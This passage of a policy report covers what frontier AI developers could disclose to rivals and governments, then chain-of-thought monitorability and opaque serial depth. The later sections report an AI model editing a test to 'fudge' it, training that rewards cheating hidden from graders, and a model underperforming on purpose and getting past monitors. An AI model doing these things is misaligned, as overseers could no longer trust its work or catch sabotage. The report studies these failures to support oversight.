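The competitive cost of disclosing a fact is what the developer loses when rivals, customers or investors learn it. Much of that loss comes from copying. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scheme for developers to report safety information to governments and to one another, and lists the exposure of intellectual property among the main deterrents. A developer should therefore ask what a rival could copy from the fact, what an attacker could do with it, and what it would show rivals about the company's lead, since close competitors may cut their precautions when they find out how close they are.

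The other two questions, which are about benefits, are how much a later agreement would need the fact and whether anyone could check it. A harmless fact isn't worth publishing if no negotiator would ever use it.

The table applies the five questions to eleven facts, ordered from training to company policy. Compute means computing power, and the chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. "Inferred" in the last column marks judgments based only on the five questions, without a published source.

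| Fact | What a rival could copy | What an attacker could use | What it shows about the lead | Agreement that would need it | How outsiders could check it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether graders see the chain of thought | Little | Nothing | Nothing | Rules on readable reasoning | Training records | Inferred |
| Training compute, in broad bands | Nothing | Nothing | Some | Limits on training runs | Comparison with training dates, data and capability | Belfield on the lead and checking; rest inferred |
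| Share of compute spent on safety | Little | Nothing | Little | Limits on how companies use compute | An audit, once the terms are fixed | Inferred |
| Full training recipe or dataset | A great deal | Some | A great deal | Hardly any | Inspection by experts | Belfield on copying datasets; rest inferred |
| Who tests the model from outside, and for how long | Nothing | Almost nothing | Little | Shared testing | Asking the testers | Belfield on attackers; rest inferred |
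| Date internal use began | Nothing | Nothing | Some, until release | Rules on internal use | Access logs and staff | Inferred |
| Share of agent activity the company monitors | Little | Some, if it exposes the gaps | Little | Rules on oversight | Samples of the logs | Inferred |
| Incidents | Little | Some, until the company fixes the flaw | Little | Notification and pausing | Partly, through the victims | Kolt and colleagues on copying; rest inferred |
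| Gap between internal and public models | Little | Little | A great deal | Pacing | Tests of both models | Inferred |
| What would make the company pause | Nothing | Little | Little | Pausing | Only when a trigger occurs | Inferred |
| What it would accept if rivals did too | Nothing | Nothing | Little | Any conditional limit | Only when rivals accept | Inferred |

The easiest facts for a developer to disclose are probably whether graders see the chain of thought, who tests the model, and what would make the company pause. A competitor couldn't use any of these facts to build a better model. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to regard their choice of outside testers as commercially sensitive, because they already name the testers in the documents they publish after training.

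The training recipe, including the data, is the clearest example of information that could hurt a developer to disclose. Companies guard their datasets because disclosure could reveal a good source of data that a rival didn't know existed. Belfield also mentions the allegation that companies fear lawsuits if people find copyrighted material in the data.

The gap between internal and public models is the hardest case, because an agreement on pacing would need this fact more than almost any other in the table, but disclosing it comes close to stating the company's lead directly. How much a company loses by disclosing it also varies. A company whose internal models are barely ahead of its public ones loses little by admitting it, except perhaps some standing with its investors.

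Incidents do fairly well on all five questions, yet companies are often reluctant to disclose them. Kolt and colleagues explain that an accident report can damage a developer's reputation and expose it to legal claims, even if the report contains no technical secrets. They add that developers may not want to take such risks without an assurance that competitors will do the same. The five questions don't cover these risks, so a developer has to consider them separately.

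Preparing the information also costs money. Belfield argues that this cost is tiny compared with that of a large training run, because the company already knows when, where and how it will train the model. That seems right for facts about training, but it's less obvious for the share of agent activity that a company monitors, because calculating that share requires counting all the activity, including the part nobody monitored.

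A developer should also apply the test to everything it has published, taken together, because harmless facts can be revealing in combination. Suppose a company announces that a training run took 90 days and used $5\times10^{26}$ operations. A rival can work out that the run averaged about $6.4\times10^{19}$ operations a second. If each chip manages $10^{15}$ operations a second in practice, the run used about 64,000 chips, and at a rent of \$2 an hour for each chip it cost about \$280 million. Belfield sees such cross-referencing as a benefit, because governments can also use it to check whether a company's figures for compute, dates, data and expected capability are consistent.

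### Making a fact cheaper to publish

The simplest way to make disclosure less harmful to a developer is to delay it. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, slides on a classic model of corporate disclosure, points out that the harm from revealing business information may shrink over time, which could help explain why companies report some figures late. When it releases a model, a developer could publish the date its staff began using it, since rivals can then test the model themselves. But OpenAI never meant to release the prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach, so under this rule its date would never be published. A fixed deadline, say four months after first use, would cover such models too. The delay has to be fairly short, since in the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation failed once a breach could stay hidden for seven months.

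Ranges work well for quantities such as compute. If the company in the example had said only that its run used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ operations, a rival could have estimated the cost only as about \$56 million to \$560 million, which is too wide to be much use. The best endpoints for a range are the levels at which rules might apply. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations and a US executive order, since revoked, used $10^{26}$, according to Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a comparison of eight policy frameworks. If an agreement set a limit at one of these endpoints, a range would be as useful as an exact figure. A range would be of little use if the agreement limited growth to 20% a year, because compute could grow tenfold without leaving the range.

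A developer can also combine many cases into one number. Neither an attacker nor an overseer can tell from "We monitor 99% of our agents' actions" which actions go unmonitored. If the agents take ten million actions a month, 100,000 go unmonitored, and all of them could come from the developer's most dangerous experiment. To guard against this, the developer could also publish the lowest share monitored for any large group of agents, without naming the group.

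A developer can disclose some facts by comparing its internal model with an open one. Anyone can download and measure an open model, so the developer can state that its own model scores no higher than a named open model on a certain test, or that it does no more hidden reasoning. Rivals learn that the developer's model is at or below a known level, but not how far below. Companies can also agree to use the same open model for comparison without revealing anything to one another. The method fails when a company is far ahead of every open model, because saying that its model scores higher doesn't show whether the lead is small or huge.

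Finally, a developer can show the full details to a third party that publishes only a conclusion. Belfield suggests this division for security. The company would say publicly whether its protections are good enough to meet its commitments, and its home government would learn what the protections are. An auditor could confirm that the gap between a company's internal and public models is within an agreed limit, without saying how large it is. This may be the only acceptable way to disclose the most sensitive facts in the table.

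If a third party vouches for a developer's disclosure, readers have to trust the third party instead. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, survey what economists know about organisations that vouch for the quality of other people's products. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agency that rates them, which gives the agency a reason to rate them generously. Some inspectors of car emissions pass cars that should fail, because a reputation for easy passes brings in business.

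Even honest auditors can produce a biased result if the developer chooses which opinion to publish. Suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a developer that should fail. If the developer can hire three auditors in turn and keep quiet about failures, its chance of getting at least one pass is $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%, if the auditors' errors are independent. Developers could prevent this by naming the auditor in advance and letting it publish the result, pass or fail.

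### Who should learn what

Belfield, Kolt and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum have each proposed who should receive which information. Their proposals differ mostly because they want the information for different purposes.

Belfield wants governments and the public to be prepared for a new model before training starts. He lists eight kinds of information:

- when training will start and end
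- how much compute it will use
- what the training data contain
- how capable and risky the company expects the model to be
- how it will watch for surprises during training
- where the computing clusters are, who owns them and what powers them
- how the company protects the model from theft and sabotage
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Belfield would publish by default, with the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commercial exception could apply to most of the list, including dates, compute, data, expected capability and the clusters, and Belfield doesn't say for any of these whether the harm to the company outweighs the benefit to society. He does observe that some secrets will come out anyway. The largest clusters are easy to identify, and satellite images can show the gas turbines beside them.

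Kolt and colleagues propose stricter limits on who receives which information. Information on how developers build and deploy their models would go only to governments. Information on risks, accidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive it only if it contributed its own. This rule gives companies a reason to join and stops outsiders from benefiting without contributing. To protect reputations, the scheme could remove the developer's name from reports to competitors and experts, while governments would still see it. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might guess the name from the tests in a report. This would happen often because there are so few frontier developers.

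Under their scheme, companies could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. The line between safeguards and product improvements isn't always clear. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both, so it's unclear whether competitors should see it.

The narrowest of the three is already in operation. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The six companies in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic,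 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer. The Forum credits the first year of sharing with concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe any of them.

The three treat a company's planned training compute differently. Belfield would publish it if the benefit to society outweighed the commercial harm, Kolt and colleagues would send it to governments, and the Forum's agreement doesn't cover it. Kolt and colleagues would also have developers report near misses, meaning accidents that almost happened, to governments, competitors and experts. The Forum prefers to keep many of them in voluntary channels, because companies may share less if every admission could trigger a formal duty to report.

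None of these proposals was designed to prepare for an agreement between competitors, and two of them would keep from competitors the facts such an agreement would need most. If governments alone knew how companies built and deployed their models, a developer would have to rely on a government's word that its rival was keeping to a limit. That might be enough for two American companies, but an American and a Chinese company would each be relying on the other's government. This is another reason to publish facts about conduct wherever doing so places little burden on the developer.

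### What silence reveals

If disclosure is voluntary, some companies will say nothing, but under the right conditions outsiders can learn from their silence. Suppose outsiders rate companies on the quality of some safety practice, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each company knows its own quality and can either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. If only the top tenth disclose, the silent companies average 0.45, and outsiders will rate each of them at that level. Every silent company above 0.45 would then do better to disclose. Once they do, the rest average 0.225, and those above that level have the same reason to disclose. This continues until every company has disclosed except perhaps the worst, which has nothing to gain. Dranove and Jin trace this result, known as unravelling, to papers that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

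In practice, plenty of companies stay silent, and the cost of disclosure is one reason. Suppose disclosing costs a company $c$, measured on the same scale as quality. The company discloses if its quality is above some threshold $T$. As Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, shows, a company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

$$T-c=E[x\mid x\le T]$$

The left side is what the company gets by disclosing a quality of $T$, minus the cost $c$ of disclosing. The right side is the average quality $x$ of the silent companies, which is how outsiders will rate the company if it stays silent. When quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is $T/2$, so $T=2c$. At a cost of 0.1, every company with quality above 0.2 discloses and the lowest fifth stay silent. At a cost of 0.25, half disclose, and at 0.5 or more, none do.

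The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia developed this idea in 1983. Zhu explains that when disclosure is costly, outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or has news that is good but not good enough to justify the cost. Lowering the cost therefore also makes the silence of the remaining companies stronger evidence of bad news.

The cost of disclosure matters only relative to the value of being treated by outsiders as the best company rather than the worst. If disclosure costs \$10 million and that difference in treatment is worth \$100 million to a company, $c$ is 0.1. If the difference is worth only \$20 million, $c$ is 0.5 and nobody discloses. Customers and governments that reward good practice can therefore encourage disclosure as much as a developer that finds a cheaper way to publish.

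Silence also loses its meaning if outsiders aren't sure that the company has the information. Smith presents a model by another accounting scholar, Ronald Dye, in which disclosure is free but there is a probability $p$ that a company never learned its own quality and can't prove that it didn't. Such companies have average quality, 0.5 in this example, and the ones with bad news can hide among them. The threshold is again the average quality of everyone who stays silent:

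$$T=\frac{p\cdot\frac12+(1-p)\,T\cdot\frac{T}{2}}{p+(1-p)\,T},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad T=\frac{\sqrt p}{1+\sqrt p}.$$

If $p$, the chance that a company did not measure something, is only 1 in 16, the threshold is 0.2. Even this small doubt protects bad performers as much as a disclosure cost of 0.1 does. If $p$ is 1 in 4, the lowest third of the companies that did measure can stay silent.

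A developer that intends to publish its monitoring figures should therefore announce early that it collects them. The announcement would be a mild commitment, because later silence would count against the developer. Under the model, a company could also avoid embarrassment by never measuring. Dranove and Jin describe a similar problem with compulsory disclosure, where a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish everything it found.

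The most important condition is that outsiders can check the claims. Otherwise, the worst company can claim a quality of 1. Dranove and Jin list several more conditions, and frontier AI meets some better than others. One is that outsiders notice when a company withholds information and draw the right conclusion. Restaurants generally kept their hygiene reports to themselves until regulators made them publish, partly because diners didn't ask. Rival AI laboratories pay far more attention to what a developer withholds than diners do to missing hygiene reports.

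Outsiders also have to agree on what counts as good. A high share of compute for safety might please a regulator and worry an investor, so a company may withhold the figure even though the regulator would welcome it. Outsiders also need a rough idea of how much companies differ, which is hard to get when no developer has published the figure before. And if a disclosure would hurt the whole industry, even the best company may prefer to say nothing. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who all avoided discussing long-term harm even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. AI developers could be just as reluctant to disclose near misses.

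People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which one player knew a fact and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but without repeated feedback, many of the other players assumed the withheld news was better than it was. Regular disclosure might provide that feedback, because readers would eventually learn what developers had withheld earlier.

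### Whether cheap facts matter

A critic could say that developers lose little by disclosing these facts because the facts matter so little. The game theory of trust seems to support this, because a company racing its rivals could make a disclosure that requires no sacrifice as easily as a restrained company could.

But a fact that is easy to publish may be hard to make true. A developer can say in one sentence that graders never see a model's chain of thought, though keeping to that practice may mean giving up a convenient way to improve the model. If outsiders can check the claim, a company that doesn't follow the practice can't credibly make it. The unravelling argument also implies that outsiders learn the most when disclosure is no burden and claims are checkable, because companies with something to hide then have no excuse for saying nothing.

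The critic has a stronger point about which facts companies will choose. A developer that chooses what to disclose will publish the figures that make it look good, and may then work on improving those figures while neglecting other things. Dranove and Jin cite research in which firms that have to disclose one kind of product quality invest more in it and less in the others. A company could raise its published share of compute for safety by reclassifying projects, or monitor a larger share of its agents' actions while paying less attention to each alert.

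A disclosure is probably trivial if no serious competitor would be embarrassed to answer the same question. Any company would confirm that it has a safety team, for example, so nobody learns much from the confirmation. But some might well be reluctant to disclose the date their staff began using an unreleased model, or the share of agent activity that nobody monitors.

The objection is strongest for agreements on pacing, which would limit the growth of capabilities. Facts about training practice and oversight could support an agreement on how companies train and supervise their models, and developers can disclose most of these facts without helping rivals much. A pacing agreement would require information about capabilities, including those of models that nobody outside the company has seen. Developers could publish ranges or delay disclosure to reveal less to rivals, but this would also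 make it harder to detect the changes the agreement is meant to limit. A developer would have to either accept a real competitive disadvantage or find an auditor that its rivals also trust.

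## Disclosing how models are trained to reason and whether that reasoning can be read

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already unilaterally published facts about how their models reason, including several unflattering ones. Such facts could support two agreements, one not to train models in ways that teach them to disguise their reasoning, and another to avoid designs in which people can't read most of the reasoning.

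### What an overseer can learn from a chain of thought

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes an AI model that wrote in its chain of thought during a software task that it would "fudge" a test. It then changed the test so that the existing code would pass, instead of fixing the code. An overseer who saw only the edited file could easily have mistaken the change for routine maintenance.

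Developers therefore run monitors, usually other AI models, that read the chain of thought alongside the model's actions and flag anything suspicious. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing from these two sources. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading the chain of thought can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the monitoring wasn't running at the time.

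Nearly all large language models are transformers, and their design gives a technical reason to expect the important reasoning to appear in the text. A transformer produces each token by passing numbers upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom for more work only as a token that the model writes and then reads, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made this argument. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some researchers at all three companies shared this view before any of the disclosures described below.

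The argument applies only to hard tasks. As the Frontier Model Forum points out in a January 2026 brief, monitoring the chain of thought will miss harms that don't require complex reasoning, because the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to cause them.

### How training can teach a model to hide its reasoning

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming task during reinforcement learning. It solves the task honestly in 10 attempts, cheats and writes about the cheating in 30, cheats without mentioning it in 5, and fails in 55. A grader that checks only the test results rewards all 45 passes equally.

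The developer wants less cheating, so it lets the grader read the chain of thought and withhold the reward whenever the text mentions a cheat. Now 15 attempts earn a reward, and a third of them are silent cheats, meaning the chain of thought doesn't mention the cheating. Before the change, the share was a ninth. Training strengthens both honest solutions and silent cheating, because both still earn a reward. If silent cheating is easier than solving the task, it could become the model's main behaviour, and the monitor would detect fewer and fewer cases while the cheating continued.

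Davies and Bearman call this kind of pressure on the chain of thought the best-documented cause of disguised reasoning. But not every form of training on the chain of thought is necessarily harmful. A developer might penalise a model for switching languages mid-thought, or reward sound intermediate steps to try to make the model safer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that rewarding good steps may turn out to be right even if it makes the chain of thought less reliable. So an outsider needs to know whether the developer trained on the chain of thought and, if so, what it rewarded or penalised.

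### Why readable reasoning is a coordination problem

A model could also use latent reasoning, working through a problem in its internal numbers and perhaps writing little or nothing until the answer. A token carries far less information than the thousands of numbers inside the model, so skipping the text could improve reasoning or make it use less compute. Delaney and colleagues describe a resulting coordination problem in which everyone might benefit if all developers kept readable designs, but each developer fears that the others will out-compete it. They call the disadvantage to developers of keeping models readable, compared with the benefit to society, the "monitorability tax".

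The size of the tax determines whether trust is enough to keep both companies' reasoning readable. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer received 4 if both companies held back and 3 if it raced while its rival held back. Suppose holding back now means keeping the reasoning readable. A company that switches to unreadable reasoning alone avoids the tax, and that saving is added to its 3. If the saving is worth less than 1, each company still prefers to stay readable, provided it trusts the other to do so. If the saving is worth more than 1, each would switch even if it were certain that the other wouldn't, and an agreement would need fast detection and some penalty.

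Nobody knows how much efficiency developers would give up by keeping reasoning readable. A *Policy Options* co-author wrote that in an informal poll of technical safety researchers, the median guess was that latent reasoning would bring a tenfold efficiency gain by the time AI reaches general human ability. The guesses varied enormously, and the sample was haphazard. The co-author suspected that companies would abandon readable reasoning if the gain exceeded about threefold.

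Delaney and colleagues suggest different remedies depending on how much developers must give up to keep their models' reasoning readable. If they give up little, companies could promise one another to keep it readable. If they give up more, a government could require readable reasoning, or refuse to buy models that fall below some standard. If governments feared that research would move abroad, they would need an international agreement.

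It is unclear whether a temporary agreement would be worth having. A few more years of readable reasoning would let researchers study capable models and use them for safety work under supervision. But if the agreement collapsed, companies might apply their accumulated computing power to the newly permitted designs all at once, and capabilities could jump dangerously. The author who ran the poll raised this worry but still leaned, without much confidence, towards preserving readable reasoning.

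### What companies disclosed about training in 2025

The public argument over disclosure began with OpenAI's GPT-5. In its evaluation of the model, METR reported that OpenAI had assured it there was "no direct training pressure" on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI also told METR that there was no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.

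Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, called later that year for every company to disclose whether and how it trains on the chain of thought. At the time, he wrote, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had published nothing about this. He found Anthropic's silence particularly striking because its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, was otherwise thorough and had a section on the faithfulness of the model's reasoning. He took the silence as weak evidence that Anthropic trained on the chain of thought, though he thought it quite likely that the company was just following its usual habit of not commenting. He wanted companies to face some pressure for leaving out important facts, so that silence would hurt them more than publishing an unflattering one. He suggested that a company worried about revealing its methods could inform a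 group such as METR, which would publish its conclusions.

Anthropic soon addressed the question in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Greenblatt thanked the company for it. When Claude Opus 4.5 followed, a reader noticed that its card apparently didn't repeat the clarification and hoped this was a mistake. It may have been, but when a statement appears in one report and not the next, readers have to guess whether the practice changed or the developer forgot to include it. Developers therefore need a fixed list of questions that they answer for every model.

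Another researcher objected to the statements themselves. OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5 covers only "direct" pressure to "hide" "misaligned" reasoning. A company could truthfully say the same after rewarding tidy chains of thought, or after using a safety technique whose effect on the chain of thought nobody had studied. Studying such effects takes a lot of extra work, and until someone does it, the company can say it isn't aware of any pressure. The researcher feared that outsiders would read a carefully worded statement as "we don't train on the chain of thought", when the company meant only that it had avoided one method from a well-known experiment. He also disagreed with OpenAI's description of GPT-5, based on the public evidence.

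Narrower questions would leave less room for this. A developer could state whether any grader whose score affected training could see the chain of thought, on roughly what share of tasks it could, and what the grader rewarded or penalised.

### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, that Astra is less monitorable than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

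According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card also shows that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor at most output lengths, so shorter answers don't explain the whole decline. Gizmodo quoted OpenAI's finding, also from the card, that merely telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

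These results are somewhat less alarming because most come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Still, a monitor that works only when the model isn't trying to evade it offers little protection in the case people worry about most.

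OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary released with the card, credits Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in how the company graded the model during reinforcement learning. It does not say whether the graders could see the chain of thought. Readers of the summary therefore learn that monitorability fell but cannot tell whether training pressure contributed.

Davies and Bearman summarise the other two companies' documents. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Claude Mythos Preview when testers used the most effective prompt. Anthropic also publishes scores for unfaithful thinking. It keeps finding such thinking, but less of it in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but judged that the chain of thought was legible and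 informative and that the model did not disguise it unprompted. After adjusting for length, it found no increase in Argon's control over its chain of thought.

All three companies published unfavorable findings about monitorability within a few months. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that one company's openness will make openness easier for others, although there is no evidence that any of the three was responding to another. OpenAI's report on Astra drew heavy scrutiny, including from US Senator Chris Van Hollen, so a decline in monitorability can evidently hurt a company's reputation. But OpenAI had released the model despite its findings, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

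### Indicators that would make reports comparable

The disclosures so far are hard to compare because each company runs its own tests. Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest presented the original *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. It proposed that every developer report four indicators and give outside experts access to raw chains of thought. The November update by Davies and Bearman counts that access as a fifth indicator and adds details of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections).

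The first of the four is naturalness, or whether a person can follow the text. An AI grader, calibrated against human ratings, would score the model's reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. It can fail in three ways: the model may settle on an answer and then justify it, it may use the text to support computation the words don't describe, or it may encode a hidden meaning in its choice of words. No single test detects all three, so the paper recommends a set of tests. The measure of detection is the share of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses.

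Uplift is how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than without it. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful actions by watching actions alone and 85 when it can also read the reasoning, the uplift is 25 points. An uplift of 5 points for the next model could mean that the chain of thought has become much less useful (60 and 65) or that monitoring of actions has improved (80 and 85), so a developer should publish the underlying figures as well as the uplift.

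Davies and Bearman audited the latest system cards and recent research from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave all three companies full marks for disclosing uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. They conclude that the whole set is feasible because at least one company has reported each indicator. That is a little generous, since no company has yet met their full standard for four of the five. A partial mark can mean that a company tested only one kind of task or published the result in a research paper instead of a system card. Google DeepMind's partial mark for faithfulness, for example, rests on separate research.

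None of the five indicators covers Greenblatt's question about training. Davies and Bearman considered 21 candidates and scored each out of 25 for how informative, measurable, checkable and practical it was. Outside access to chains of thought scored 22. Training pressure on the chain of thought scored only 12, despite top marks for informativeness, because outsiders can't check it and companies regard it as highly sensitive. Davies and Bearman based the scores on their own judgment, and about ten researchers reviewed them.

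This seems to contradict the earlier assessment that a developer could disclose with little downside whether graders see the chain of thought, but the two judgments probably concern different amounts of detail. A rival could copy almost nothing from a yes or no answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published brief statements. A full account of what the graders reward would reveal part of the training recipe. The low score for checking is a more serious problem. Outsiders don't have the training records that could settle the question, and a model that has learned to disguise its reasoning may look much like one with nothing to disguise.

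### Measuring how much reasoning a design can hide

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth, roughly, as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step. It can be calculated from the model's design. Monitorability can be tested only once the model exists, when the company may already have spent a great deal on training.

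To calculate a model's opaque serial depth, researchers break its computation into simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time and count as one step. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps, because the model can add four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the final pair. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps. The researchers then mark the points that a person can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought, and count the steps in the longest path that avoids them.

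The value is formally defined as the smallest depth of any reasonably sized network of operations that does the same job. Finding that minimum is generally impractical, but the depth of any network that works is an upper bound. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, calculated bounds by hand of 4,490 for the smallest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family and 11,662 for the largest. Their automatic calculator takes seconds and gives bounds about 28% higher.

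In November, researchers at Redwood Research published a more specific version. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width of each layer, $S$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers of width 8,192 ($2^{13}$) and a text of 131,072 tokens ($2^{17}$), each layer contributes $52+17+17=86$ steps, so the depth is 5,160.

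A recurrent model sends its internal numbers through the same layers again. In one form, the looped transformer, it repeats the layers several times before producing each token. In a more radical form of latent reasoning, it feeds one internal "thought" into the next without writing a token at all. With the same 60 layers, the results differ greatly:

| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
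|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a readable chain of thought of any length up to the limit | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Looped four times for each token | 4 × 5,160 | 20,640 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in open models, and even a much larger standard transformer would be only somewhat deeper. Depth therefore clearly distinguishes today's designs from models that do extensive latent reasoning, but less clearly from lightly looped models, since 60 layers used twice are as deep as 120 layers used once.

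Deciding which points count as readable is difficult. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating human material, and if developers haven't added new kinds of output or converted the tokens into a code for something else. By this rule, ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the depth, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. They chose this rule so that a developer can work out the depth before training begins. But a model with a low depth could still be hard to monitor, so reports of depth can't replace disclosures about training.

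The measure has other gaps. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition, which counts long sequences of very small calculations. If several deeply recurrent models switched from exchanging text to exchanging internal numbers, the measured depth might not reflect the change. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows that the measure can be applied to unfamiliar designs by computing bounds for a Google model that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one.

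### OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. The method is commercially attractive, according to Fortune (2026), because it can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. Recurrent depth also means that part of the reasoning never appears in words.

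Jakub Pachocki responded publicly within hours. According to the post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He disclosed that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The disclosure was unilateral and meant to influence what rivals expected of OpenAI. A competitor that wrongly believed OpenAI had moved to deep latent reasoning might have hurried to do the same, much as the United States built missiles to close a gap that didn't exist.

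The statement was useful, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the comparison into a number. Sheffield and colleagues also think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models without contradicting Pachocki.

Greenblatt replied that Astra might have a "dial", currently at a low setting, that OpenAI could easily turn up. He asked whether the company could make the model reason at much greater depth with little or no further training, whether Astra's hidden reasoning abilities were already above trend, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more depth in future. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka was less concerned, because extra passes through the layers add hidden computation before each token, but so does making the model bigger, which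 developers do all the time.

Raschka is right about two models of equal depth, but a developer can more easily make a looped model deeper after training. One experimental looped model ran at 64 loops after being trained mostly on fewer, whereas an ordinary model can't gain layers once it is trained. It isn't clear that adding loops after training would work in frontier models. The larger looped models in the post's survey have used only two to four loops, though the post's author had an AI model compile the survey and hadn't read most of the papers.

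Experts also disagree about how much depth is dangerous. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, suggested a threshold of 100,000 serial operations for saying that a model no longer relies mainly on text. He estimated that GPT-3 used about 400 for each token. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute considers such limits nearly worthless, because experts on circuit complexity tell him that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule much out. Some early experiments support his caution, suggesting that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without writing out its reasoning. The researchers don't have much confidence in the exact figure, but if it is roughly right, a depth "within a factor of two" could still mean a large difference in the length of task a model can do this way.

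### Redwood Research's proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out, in three parts, what companies should publish routinely.

Companies would first report the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across their models, after an outside party had verified it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes the company doesn't intend to release. They would have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face agents if it met that capability threshold. The outside party wouldn't have to see the designs. Interviews with employees and a way for them to report false statements might be enough.

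Redwood suggests that companies report each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, with both calculated by the same method. In the worked example, if the standard model were public and the company reported that its looped model was four times as deep, anyone could calculate the figure of 20,640. Alternatively, a company could measure what its models can do without a chain of thought and show whether a new design raises that ability out of proportion to overall capability.

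The second part is evidence about monitorability itself, which companies would publish perhaps every six months. They would report their results and their views on how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check the company's description of them, run their own experiments and publish their findings. Ideally the evidence would include stress tests, in which testers make a model as good at hiding as they can and then measure how often it can do something forbidden without the monitor noticing. Other tests would measure how plainly the chain of thought reveals real misbehaviour and how accurately investigators can explain what caused it.

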